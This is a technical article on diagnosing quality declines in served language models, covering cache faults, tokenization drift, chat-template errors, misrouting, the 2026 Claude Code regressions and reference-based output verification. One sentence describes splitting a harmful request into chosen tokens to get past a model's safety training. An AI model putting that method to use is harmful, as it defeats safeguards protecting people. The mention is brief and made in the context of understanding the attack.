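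Restarting the server empties the cache, but it also destroys the damaged block. In vLLM, engineers can instead test the cache by changing a request's "cache salt", an extra value that changes the hashes used to find matching blocks without changing the tokens that the model reads. If a failure recurs with the old salt and disappears with a new one, the likely cause is the cached data rather than the prompt's wording. The old block usually stays in memory for a while, so engineers can still examine it.

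## Faults in the text the model receives

A server with correct arithmetic and an intact cache can still produce a bad reply if the model receives the wrong tokens. These faults are easy to miss because the same text can be split into different tokens.

### One text, several token sequences

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. They break a text into very small pieces, then join neighboring pieces by applying a fixed list of merges in order. Suppose the list joins A and V, then H and AV, then I and N, then IN and G, and finally AV and ING. "SAVING" becomes S+AVING, but "HAVING" becomes HAV+ING because the tokenizer joins H to AV before it reaches the last merge.

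A model writes by picking one token at a time, without following this list. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a model gives at least a small probability to every possible token sequence. It can therefore write "HAVING" as H+AVING, an example from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*. The reply looks normal, but if software saves it as text and encodes it again later, the model receives HAV+ING instead.

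Many chat services routinely re-encode the model's earlier replies because their interfaces exchange text. With each new message, the server rebuilds the prompt from the whole conversation. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) measured how often re-encoding changes the tokens of a reply, using four open models in three settings each. It changed 4.1% to 5.2% of the smallest model's replies to school math problems, and at most 0.39% of replies in every other setting. The changed tokens never exceeded 0.08% of the total.

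The replies were short, though, and a long task can contain many of them. At 0.39% per reply, a conversation with 100 replies would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one change.

Changes this small probably do little harm. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, randomly re-split entire prompts into smaller tokens without altering the text. Across 20 tests, three models with extra training in following instructions kept 93.4%, 87.7% and 73.1% of their usual performance. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. On average, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its usual score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. A faulty tokenizer that re-split every prompt could therefore weaken a model noticeably while the text in the logs looked correct.

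Ghosh and Jyothi also cite a demonstration that splitting a harmful request into specially chosen tokens can get it past a model's safety training. A service that accepts token numbers directly would be exposed to this attack, but a user who can send only text cannot control the split.

Re-encoding also matters in reinforcement learning, where the training code may adjust the model using tokens the model never chose. Dong and Qin split about one token in 25, which is about 50 times the highest rate of change they found in practice. This changed a single training update roughly half as much as using a different batch of replies did. When they split one token in ten throughout training, the model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, but its average lead of 1.6 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance.

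### Replacing a word with itself

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue that alternative token sequences can make a model fail at a very simple task. They put brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, ignoring common words such as "the", and told models to replace only the bracketed words. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had between 270 million and 30 billion parameters.

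Ayoobi and colleagues ran more than 11,000 trials in which models were asked to replace words. The models sometimes returned the original word in different tokens, which the researchers call a phantom edit. For example, a model might return the single token "unbelievable" as un+bel+ievable. They think the model treats a change in token IDs as a completed edit. They found phantom edits at every model size and describe the rate as "non-trivial". Some of the larger Gemma and Qwen models were no better at replacing words than smaller ones.

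Some of the phantom edits may be cases where the model ignored the instruction and copied the word without its brackets. In one Gemma model, about 72% of phantom edits swapped a single token for another single token. Vocabularies often contain two tokens for a word, one with a space in front and one without, and the paper attributes these swaps largely to such pairs. The brackets could cause a swap because a word directly after a bracket has no space before it, while the same word in running text usually does. A model that only dropped the brackets would then appear to have made a phantom edit.

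When Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits, the rate of these edits fell to between about 0% and 5%. Most models also left fewer words unchanged, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could already do the task. But blocking a word's tokens makes that word harder to write whatever caused the phantom edits, so the experiment does not establish that the tokenizer caused them.

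### The tokenizer or the weights

Ayoobi and colleagues attribute the defect to the tokenizer and argue that building larger models will not remove it. Other experiments suggest that the defect is in the weights. Zheng and colleagues found that base models, which have had no instruction training, wrote nonsense when given re-split text, while instruction-tuned versions with the same tokenizer replied fluently. Ghosh and Jyothi made models less sensitive to how text is split by fine-tuning them on several splits of the same text, and training on English alone also helped in other languages.

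Changing only how text is split into tokens can also fix some failures. Llama-3.1-8B normally receives long numbers in three-digit groups counted from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100+000+0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as commas do, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The tokenizer and the weights therefore together cause these failures. Developers train the weights with a particular tokenizer, and Ayoobi and colleagues acknowledge that replacing it without retraining usually damages the model. A correct implementation must use the matching pair, so a failure that occurs with that pair is model-generated. If the server loads another tokenizer or an outdated version, any resulting failure is a serving fault.

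### Errors in the chat template

Mistakes in the chat template usually change the text as well as the tokens. *No Token Left Behind*, LMSYS's guide to keeping tokens intact during training, gives an example in which a model writes a tool call with no spaces after its commas and colons. The server converts the call into structured data so that the tool can run. When the template later turns the data back into text, it adds the spaces, so the model reads different tokens with the same meaning. vLLM warns that the conversion can also correct a malformed call, in which case the saved conversation no longer shows the model's error.

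Line breaks can go missing between messages. Qwen3 stops generating at its end-of-message marker, but its template always puts a line break after that marker. Software that appends the next message directly to the model's tokens omits the line break, so LMSYS adds it back.

Two copies of the same weights can also come with different templates. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people who run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to use copies whose templates include particular updates. For Kimi K3, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a program that replaces the usual template and encodes each message with the exact control tokens that mark the parts of a conversation.

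Some templates deliberately remove old reasoning. According to LMSYS, the Qwen3 and Kimi K2 templates delete the model's reasoning from before the last user message. This suits chats where each user message asks a new question. But some agent software labels terminal output or error notices as user messages, which causes the template to delete the reasoning behind a task that is still in progress.

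MiniMax's M2 model works best when its earlier reasoning stays in the conversation. MiniMax (2025) found that without that reasoning, the model's score fell from 87 to 64 on Tau², a test of customer-service tasks, and from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it fell only from 69.4 to 67.2. Since removing reasoning may be correct for some models but a fault for others, an investigator needs to know what the model's developer intended.

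### A marker in the wrong place

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a control token can make a model look incompetent. The team, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench Verified. The model solved 42% of the tasks, although OpenAI had reported 62%.

The model writes its reasoning, tool calls and final answers as one stream, separated by control tokens, and the server has to divide the stream into those parts. At temperature 1, the model occasionally put a control token in the wrong place. The server then returned what looked like an ordinary tool call, but it had no contents or had the token's text attached to the tool's name.

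In one task, the model tried to read part of a file, but the agent software rejected the call because a stray marker had altered the tool's name and the result matched no tool. The model couldn't see the marker, so in its next reasoning it attributed the rejection to its own mistake. After a second attempt also failed, it ran a search instead. Someone reading the transcript would probably have blamed the model.

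During a long task, most of each prompt should already be in the prefix cache. Gupta and colleagues noticed that cache use sometimes dropped to zero partway through, which meant that the conversation sent back to the server no longer matched the server's copy. They changed the server to report a damaged reply as an error, so that the agent would ask for a new one. With this change, the score rose to 64.64%. A corrected version of vLLM produced no such errors.

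They conclude that the fault lay in the server, not the weights. But by their account, the failure began when the model misplaced a marker. The server's fault was presenting the damaged output as a real tool call.

The reverse error is also possible. Dong and Qin found three replies in which a Llama model had spelled out a marker in ordinary tokens. Re-encoding turned the spelling into a real marker, so text that only mentioned a message boundary could create an actual one.

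Yu and colleagues found 51 text-processing defects among 705 user-reported failures in open models. Control tokens caused most of them (37), and the other 14 were errors in tokenization itself. Ten of the 51 defects caused crashes. The other 41 are the tokenizer cases counted earlier, which make up 17.2% of the 239 reports of incorrect functionality.

Most tokenizer defects in the study by Yu and colleagues led to incorrect output, which they call a "distinctive signature" of these defects. But most incorrect output had another cause. Software versions and settings were more common causes than tokenizer defects, so an investigator should still check them. The 17.2% share may be somewhat low, because the study counted an updated tokenizer that didn't work with vLLM as a software incompatibility. The data end in April 2025 and come from people running open models themselves, so the share in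 large commercial services could be quite different.

### The Claude Code stale-session bug

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity. By then the stored results for the conversation would have left the cache, and the server would have to process the whole prompt again. To shorten the prompt, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once and then go back to keeping all of it.

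A bug made the deletion continue on every turn until the session ended. Each request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. The table gives a simplified example in which the model writes one block, labeled A, B or C, on each turn after the pause.

| Turn after the pause | New reasoning the model should see | New reasoning it saw with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 | A, B | B |
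| 4 | A, B, C | C |

Suppose block A contained the decision to leave a file alone because another program depended on it. By the third turn, the model's input would still include its edits and the user's messages, but not its reason for avoiding that file. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the reasoning from the current turn was lost too. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

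Each deletion the bug made also changed an earlier part of the prompt, so the server could not reuse its cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly. As with gpt-oss, a drop in cache use was a sign that the conversation had changed.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It required an hour's pause, so a test that started a fresh session would never have triggered it.

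Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a corrected version on April 10. The company's account does not describe the test that confirmed the cause. As a further check, engineers ran Anthropic's automated reviewer on the code changes that had introduced the bug. With all the related code available, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that the error was visible in the code, although it is easier to find a bug when reviewing only changes already known to be bad than when reviewing every change.

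The bug was in the product layer and affected both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Complaints about it overlapped with complaints about Anthropic's changes to reasoning effort and reply length, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

### Tokens and summaries in Codex

OpenAI looked for changes in the model's input during its 2025 investigation of Codex. The Responses API turns Codex's requests into tokens, and the team reviewed more than 100 changes to the code of the API and the libraries it uses. They also compared the raw token IDs that versions of the API from several months had sent to the model. Tibo reports only one difference, the two stray line breaks mentioned earlier, and does not describe the analysis that led the team to judge them harmless.

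Such a comparison can reveal a change in how the API encodes a request, but not a change in what Codex puts in the request. The team therefore also tested two months of changes to Codex's prompts and concluded that they had not contributed to a decline.

The way Codex handles long conversations affected performance, which fell with repeated compaction. In each compaction, Codex asks the model for a summary, clears the conversation and starts again with the summary as the first message.

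One reason for the decline is that Codex could summarize an earlier summary, so a detail lost once would not return. If each summary kept 90% of the details that mattered, 59% would remain after five. OpenAI changed Codex to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning that recommends new, shorter conversations. Tibo gives no figures for the decline or for how much the change helped.

Removing part of the history is a common design choice. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) mentions similar summaries in Claude Code and another coding assistant, and a setting in Z.ai's models that deletes the reasoning from every turn but the last. Such a loss is a product-layer cause even when the software works as its developers intended. The weights can also contribute, because the model writes the summary and may leave out something important.

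### Comparing the tokens received with those intended

The most direct test for all these faults is to compare the tokens the model received with the tokens it should have received, provided someone recorded them. vLLM has an option that returns the token IDs of both the prompt and the reply. Its developers added this for training, but it also lets an investigator examine a request without tokenizing the saved text again.

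LMSYS first checks that the markers between messages are the same and in the same order. It then turns the tokens between the markers back into text and compares the text. Unlike a strict token comparison, this doesn't flag a word that has harmlessly been split into tokens differently, such as H+AVING and HAV+ING, but it still catches a missing message or an extra marker. Templates often alter the spacing in a model's own replies, so LMSYS records those differences without treating them as critical. It counts any difference in the markers or in the other messages as a bug.

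If the tokens match, the input did not cause the failure, and the investigator can check the weights, the arithmetic, the cache and the sampler. If they differ, the difference may still be irrelevant, as OpenAI concluded about the line breaks. Replaying both versions of the prompt would show whether the difference matters.

An investigator has to determine the intended tokens independently of the software under suspicion. A comparison with an older version can find only what has changed since then. In the Claude Code case, the tokens that reached the model would have matched the request, because the request itself specified that the reasoning be removed. To find that bug, an investigator would have had to work out from the full conversation what Claude Code was supposed to send.

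## Faults in routing and changes of configuration

A request with the right tokens can still go to a server configured for a different job. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's router began sending some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. The error first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share of affected requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and had released the fix to all platforms by September 18.

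Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse replies to short requests. Engineers often extend a context window by rescaling the numbers that encode each token's position, which can make short texts slightly unfamiliar to the model. This may have caused the worse replies. The router sent these requests to the wrong servers, so this was a serving fault even if each server followed its own settings.

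The error predated the load-balancing change, which multiplied the affected share by as much as 20. Reversing the change would have stopped most of the complaints without fixing the fault.

### Why users disagreed

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages would probably go there too. Sticky routing lets a server reuse its KV cache, but it also concentrates the harm from a bad server on a few people.

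Suppose 16% of requests go to the wrong server and each user sends 20 messages. If the router chose a server independently for each message, 97% of users would get at least one bad reply, and the average user would get about three. With perfectly sticky routing, which keeps each user on the same server, 16% of users would get 20 bad replies and everyone else would get none. The average is the same, but with sticky routing some users would call the model useless while most would see nothing wrong.

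About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If each message had been routed independently, even the initial error rate of 0.8% would have affected 55% of people who sent 100 messages. The lower figure fits sticky routing, although many users may have sent far fewer than 100 messages, which would also lower it.

The share of requests affected also varied by platform. The error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A company using Claude through Google could have seen no change during the worst week for Claude Code.

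Sticky routing can also mislead a user about the cause. Starting a new conversation might move the user to a healthy server, and the improvement would wrongly suggest that the old conversation had grown too long or confusing.

### How averaging hides a fault

A test of the whole service would have had trouble detecting this error. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% on the requests it affects (both figures are invented). A team gives one group of test questions to a healthy service and another group to the suspect one. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fault, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Each group then needs about n questions:

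n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / d²

Here d is the drop in measured accuracy, 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level, and 0.8 × 0.2 is the variance of the result on a single question. If the team tests the affected servers separately, d is 0.10. If only 16% of the test questions reach those servers, d falls to 0.16 × 0.10, or 0.016.

| What the team tests | Measured accuracy | Drop | Questions per group |
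|---|---|---|---|
| Affected servers only | 70% | 10 points | about 250 |
| All traffic, 16% affected | 78.4% | 1.6 points | about 9,800 |
| All traffic, 0.8% affected | 79.92% | 0.08 points | about 3.9 million |

Because the formula squares the drop, halving the affected share quadruples the number of questions needed. No ordinary evaluation of the whole service could have detected a drop of this size in the first weeks of Anthropic's routing error.

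Testing each kind of server separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten kinds of server and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 40%. To keep the overall risk near 5%, the team has to lower the risk on each test to 0.5%, which takes about 430 questions per kind. The total for all ten kinds is about 4,300 questions, less than half the number needed for a single group when 16% of traffic is affected.

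This works only if the team groups the servers by the property that the fault varies with. Grouping them by chip type would not isolate a fault that varies with the context-window setting. Sticky routing can also hide a fault, because a router might send an entire test run to one server. In the invented example, such a run would have an 84% chance of missing the fault completely, however many questions it contained.

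Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that giving both versions the same questions greatly reduces the testing needed. Their method ignores questions on which the two versions score the same, and counts those that only the original got right and those that only the new version got right. If the versions are equally good, the two counts should be about equal, so a much higher count for the original is evidence of a decline.

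When the researchers reran an unchanged Llama model on 25,282 questions, 1.3% of the results flipped, about equally in both directions. Changing the engine, the chip or the number of chips flipped up to 2.8% of the results, again with no sign of a real decline. With about 20,000 questions, the method detected a drop of only 0.3 percentage points in a larger Llama model whose KV cache used 8-bit numbers.

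In the formula above, pairing replaces 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 with the share of questions whose results differ. If healthy servers disagree on 2.5% of questions and the fault only turns right answers into wrong ones, the 9,800 falls to about 1,300, and the 3.9 million to about 320,000. Pairing therefore helps considerably, but testing the right servers separately still has an advantage. The reduction would be smaller for models that write long chains of reasoning, because their answers flip more often.

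Kübler and colleagues faced a similar choice between pooling and splitting test questions from different tasks. In simulations, pooling all the questions worked best when a decline affected every task. When it affected only one, it was better to pick the task with the most striking drop and calculate how often chance alone would produce a drop that striking in at least one task. A company could apply the same procedure to its server types.

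### OpenAI's search for bad servers

During the Codex investigation, OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight problems with some older machines. It also trained models to predict hourly user retention (whether people keep using the product). The inputs included the server cluster, hardware, model, Codex version, operating system, time of day and user's subscription. If retention is lower on one cluster after controlling for the other inputs, that cluster may be producing worse replies.

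Measuring retention draws on data from every user and doesn't require anyone to grade the replies. But people stop using a product for many reasons, and a cluster might serve a region or type of work where users tend to leave sooner. According to Tibo, the retention analysis gave the hardware evaluations "some support". The team removed the older machines but published no figures for how much worse they had been.

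The company also audited and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn a piece of code on or off for some users or servers, and began removing 80 more. Sixty switches allow about a billion billion combinations, far too many to test, and a fault might appear in only a few of them. Removing flags makes a system easier to investigate, but if complaints stop after 60 flags are removed at once, nobody can tell which one caused the problem.

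OpenAI's employees switched to the same setup as outside customers, and an improved feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. This approach avoids the dilution problem because it starts from replies that someone has found to be bad, but it depends on which users report them.

The team found no single large cause that would explain a steady decline, and attributed the complaints to smaller problems and changes in how people used Codex. That conclusion is plausible, but the team did not estimate how much each problem contributed, so some of the decline may have had a cause it did not find.

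### When the router chooses the model

Some products also use a router to decide which model answers. ChatGPT had one, called the autoswitcher, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and it failed for part of launch day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber." People were judging the new model partly by replies to prompts that a working router would have sent to a different model.

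In the full post (reproduced in Willison, 2025), Altman also promised to adjust the autoswitcher's boundary for choosing a model and to make it clearer which model was answering. Moving that boundary is a change of configuration rather than a repair, because a switcher that works perfectly can still send too many hard questions to a weaker model. Companies also sometimes substitute a model on purpose. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Codex user describes discovering such a substitution from a model name in the logs.

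### A lower default for reasoning effort

Users can mistake an intended change for a decline in the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Code ran it at high reasoning effort by default. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results for most tasks but was much faster. The company made medium the default on March 4 and explained the change in a message inside the product.

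Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default. Claude Code sends the effort level with each request, so the change did not affect developers who called the models directly. A user could have tested whether the lower effort level was the cause by setting it back to high and repeating the same task several times.

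The dilution problem applies to tasks as well as servers, so a small average loss may have hidden a larger loss on difficult work. If medium effort lowered the success rate by 10 points on the hardest 10% of tasks and made no difference on the others, the average would fall by only one point. Someone who used Claude Code mainly for those hardest tasks would see the full 10-point drop.

Anthropic wrote in its account of these events that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but the company had knowingly accepted slightly lower quality to gain speed.

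A change in the display made the evidence harder to interpret. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny) explained in reply to a user's detailed analysis that one setting hid the model's thinking from the screen without reducing it. Users could easily have concluded that the model had stopped reasoning.

Records of the model's actions are more reliable here than records of what it displayed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching before it acted to editing straight away. Hiding the reasoning would not by itself cause that shift, but lower effort or the bug that deleted earlier reasoning might. The audit therefore supports a real decline but does not identify its cause.

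### Finding a harmful line in the prompt

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its replies, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed one line of the prompt at a time and repeated its evaluations, a method called ablation. If the score rises without a line, that line was probably lowering it. Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations than before the release, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the limit on April 20.

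This method takes many runs. If a model normally scores 80%, detecting a drop of 3 percentage points by the earlier formula takes about 2,800 questions for each version of the prompt. Checking 30 lines separately would take about 87,000 runs, including those with the full prompt. Pairing the questions would reduce that number, but less than it does for a change of server, because changing the instructions alters many more replies.

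Removing one line at a time can also miss the effect of overlapping instructions. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing one may change little because the other remains. Anthropic said the length limit caused the loss in combination with other prompt changes, so the loss might have been different with another prompt.

Anthropic did not publish the margin of error for the 3% figure. When a team tests many lines on many evaluations, some will show a drop by chance. The same result in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, although both models may have answered the same questions. In any case, reversing the change had little downside, so Anthropic did not need strong proof before acting.

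InfoQ reports that one user found length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a program to counteract five bad habits and got better results, which InfoQ considers confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the program also made the model reread its sources and check its work, so we can't attribute the improvement to overriding the length limit alone.

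### Several causes on different dates

The table shows when each of Claude Code's three problems in the spring of 2026 was in effect for people running the latest version.

| Dates in 2026 | Active problem | Sessions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Lower effort | Those at the default setting |
| March 26 to April 7 | Lower effort and deleted reasoning | Those at the default setting, and some resumed after an hour's pause |
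| April 7 to 10 | Deleted reasoning | Some resumed after an hour's pause |
| April 10 to 16 | None of the three | None |
| April 16 to 20 | Length limit | All sessions with the new prompt |

A user who always chose high effort and never took long breaks would have noticed nothing until April 16. Someone who kept the default and often returned to old sessions might have seen a decline in early March, a worse one in late March, a recovery in stages and then another decline. Together, their complaints would suggest a deterioration with no clear start or end.

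Repairing one problem would not have stopped all the complaints. When Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, the model was still forgetful in resumed sessions, so an engineer watching only the number of complaints might have concluded that the change had failed. Grouping the complaints by effort setting, length of pause and software version would have separated the effects of the different problems.

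The routing error and the token-selection faults of 2025 overlapped, and each produced different symptoms. Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ, described the result as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause." Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic had no clear way to link online reports to recent infrastructure changes and did not immediately see the connection.

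### Why the evaluations missed both declines

Anthropic's evaluations failed to catch the faults in 2025 partly because Claude could recover from isolated mistakes. The company also did not run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served its customers, and an evaluation on a correctly configured test server can't detect a router that sends customers to a different server. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples of the faults by hand.

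In 2026, many employees used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. The evaluation that later showed the drop was not among those run before the length limit was released, and the reasoning bug appeared only after an hour's pause. Adding more questions of the same kind to the evaluations would not have fixed these gaps.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available measurement could detect from those that a known measurement would have caught if it had been in place. The routing error is of the second kind, because testing each type of server separately could have found it. Of 36 public incidents involving AI and other automated systems, Bajaj classifies 53% as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual reviews, often weeks or months later. We can't infer from this figure how common such failures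 are, because the sample excludes incidents that nobody discovered, and harmful incidents are more likely to become public.

Outside trackers have trouble detecting small or brief declines. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. A change in one day's score must reach about 13.8 points to be statistically significant, and even with four weeks of testing, or 1,400 tasks, the threshold is 2.3 points. The length limit lasted about four days, or 200 tasks at that rate, for which the threshold would be roughly 7 points, more than twice the drop that Anthropic found.

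Choosing better questions can make an evaluation more sensitive without making it larger. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on a test of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 questions whose results changed when the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits.

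After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on its production systems. After the 2026 problems, it promised that more employees would use the exact public version, that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change, and that it would gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. A gradual release limits the harm but makes a bad change harder to detect. If 1% of users receive the change, the overall score will hardly move, so the company has to compare those users with everyone else.

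A program can also detect routing errors more directly, without statistics, by comparing the type of server that handled each request with the type meant for requests of that length. A single mismatch reveals the error. This check would not have flagged the lower effort setting or the length limit, because Claude Code was applying both as Anthropic intended.

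## Checking an output against a trusted copy of the model

An investigator who has the model's weights can check a single reply instead of relying on average scores. They give the recorded prompt and reply to a trusted implementation, which computes how probable each token in the reply was, given the tokens before it. Because the trusted copy doesn't write a reply of its own, it can process every position in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times faster than generation.

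The check works even if the failure never happens again, because the trusted copy is run on the tokens the server chose. In a reply that switches to Korean, nearly all the evidence is in the first Korean token, since the later ones are likely once the first has appeared.

### Tokens a correct sampler would not choose

If a service uses top-p filtering at 0.95, a correct sampler could not produce a token far outside the set that the filter keeps, but numerical variation could lead it to produce one just outside it.

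Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 9.98%. They add up to 94.98%, just short of the filter's 95% threshold, so the server also keeps the fourth token, which has a probability of 3%. On the trusted copy, slightly different rounding makes the total 95.01%, so the filter removes the fourth token. The server still applied the filter correctly. But if the more likely tokens had added up to 99.99% on the trusted copy, rounding would not explain why the server allowed the fourth.

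Tokens near the edge of the trusted copy's filters can fall outside them even when the server is correct. In tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that up to 12 in 10,000 tokens from correct vLLM servers fell outside the filters, compared with 114 in 10,000 from a server with 4-bit weights. At 12 in 10,000, nearly half of all 500-token replies from a correct server would contain at least one such token.

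At temperature 0, the equivalent check is the near-tie test described earlier. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) tested this with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. The result should match ordinary decoding exactly, but rounding differs between the two methods, and 6% of 2,700 replies diverged. They diverged at 47 distinct points, where the top two scores were never more than 0.023 apart. The typical gap across all positions was 3.0. Excusing near-ties would therefore have prevented any false alarms, and could have missed a real fault at only the 1.1% of positions where the gap was small enough.

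*MarginGate* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the batch changes, and finds no measurable drift in the stored keys and values before the first changed token. This suggests that rounding errors do not build up until they cause a large mistake.

### From a probability to the odds of a fault

A low probability on the trusted copy is not the same as a high probability of a fault. The investigator also has to consider how common faults are and how often a fault would produce the same output. Bayes' rule combines these:

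odds of a fault after seeing the output = odds before × P(output | fault) / P(output | reference)

Suppose 1% of replies come from a faulty server, so the odds of a fault before seeing the output are 1 to 99. A stray Thai character appears in 1 in 100 replies from the faulty server and 1 in a million from a correct one. The character is 10,000 times as likely to appear in a reply from the faulty server, so seeing it raises the odds of a fault to 10,000 to 99, a probability of about 99%. Suppose ordinary bad advice appears in 12% of replies from the faulty server and 10% from a correct one. It is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the faulty server, so seeing it raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 1.2%.

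Out of a million replies, the faulty server produces 10,000, and about 100 of those contain stray Thai. The correct servers produce the other 990,000, of which about one contains stray Thai. The faulty server gives bad advice in 1,200 replies, while the correct servers give it in 99,000.

The investigator can compute P(output | reference) from the trusted copy, but has to guess P(output | fault) because nobody has identified the fault yet. If the fault put Thai in only 1 in 10,000 replies, the probability of a fault would be about 50% instead of 99%. The bad advice is informative only across many replies. If the investigator knew that a set of replies all came from the same server, raising the probability of a fault from 1% to 99% would take about 4,400 replies on average.

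### Token-DiFR

The sampler draws each token at random, so many different tokens are acceptable at each step. An investigator who can reproduce the draw can apply a much stricter test. Karvonen and colleagues call their version of this test Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference).

Many serving engines, including vLLM, sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The engine draws these numbers from a Gumbel distribution and multiplies them by the temperature before adding them, so it chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it at that temperature. A seed determines the whole sequence of random numbers, so a server and a trusted copy with the same seed add the same numbers.

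The table applies this to the invented scores from the first section, at temperature 1 and with no filter.

| Next token | Score | Random number | Total | Divergence if the server chose this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 3 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Removing | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| So | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| You | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Korean word for "remove" | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 4.4 |

The trusted copy would choose "Removing". The divergence is zero if the server chose it too, and otherwise it is the difference between the two totals. Without the seed, the token "If" would look unremarkable because it has a 64% probability, but with this seed a correct server should not have chosen it. When the trusted copy's filters would have removed the server's token, the divergence is infinite, so the method replaces it with a fixed maximum. The investigator then averages the divergence over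 many tokens and compares the result with the range from servers known to be correct.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine configurations, with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per reply, or up to about a million tokens per configuration. One configuration was the reference. Four others were also correct but used different chips, a different number of chips or different software. The remaining four each had a deliberate error: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

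The table gives AUC values for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. AUC measures how often a batch of tokens from the faulty configuration scores higher than one from a correct configuration. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.515 |
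| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

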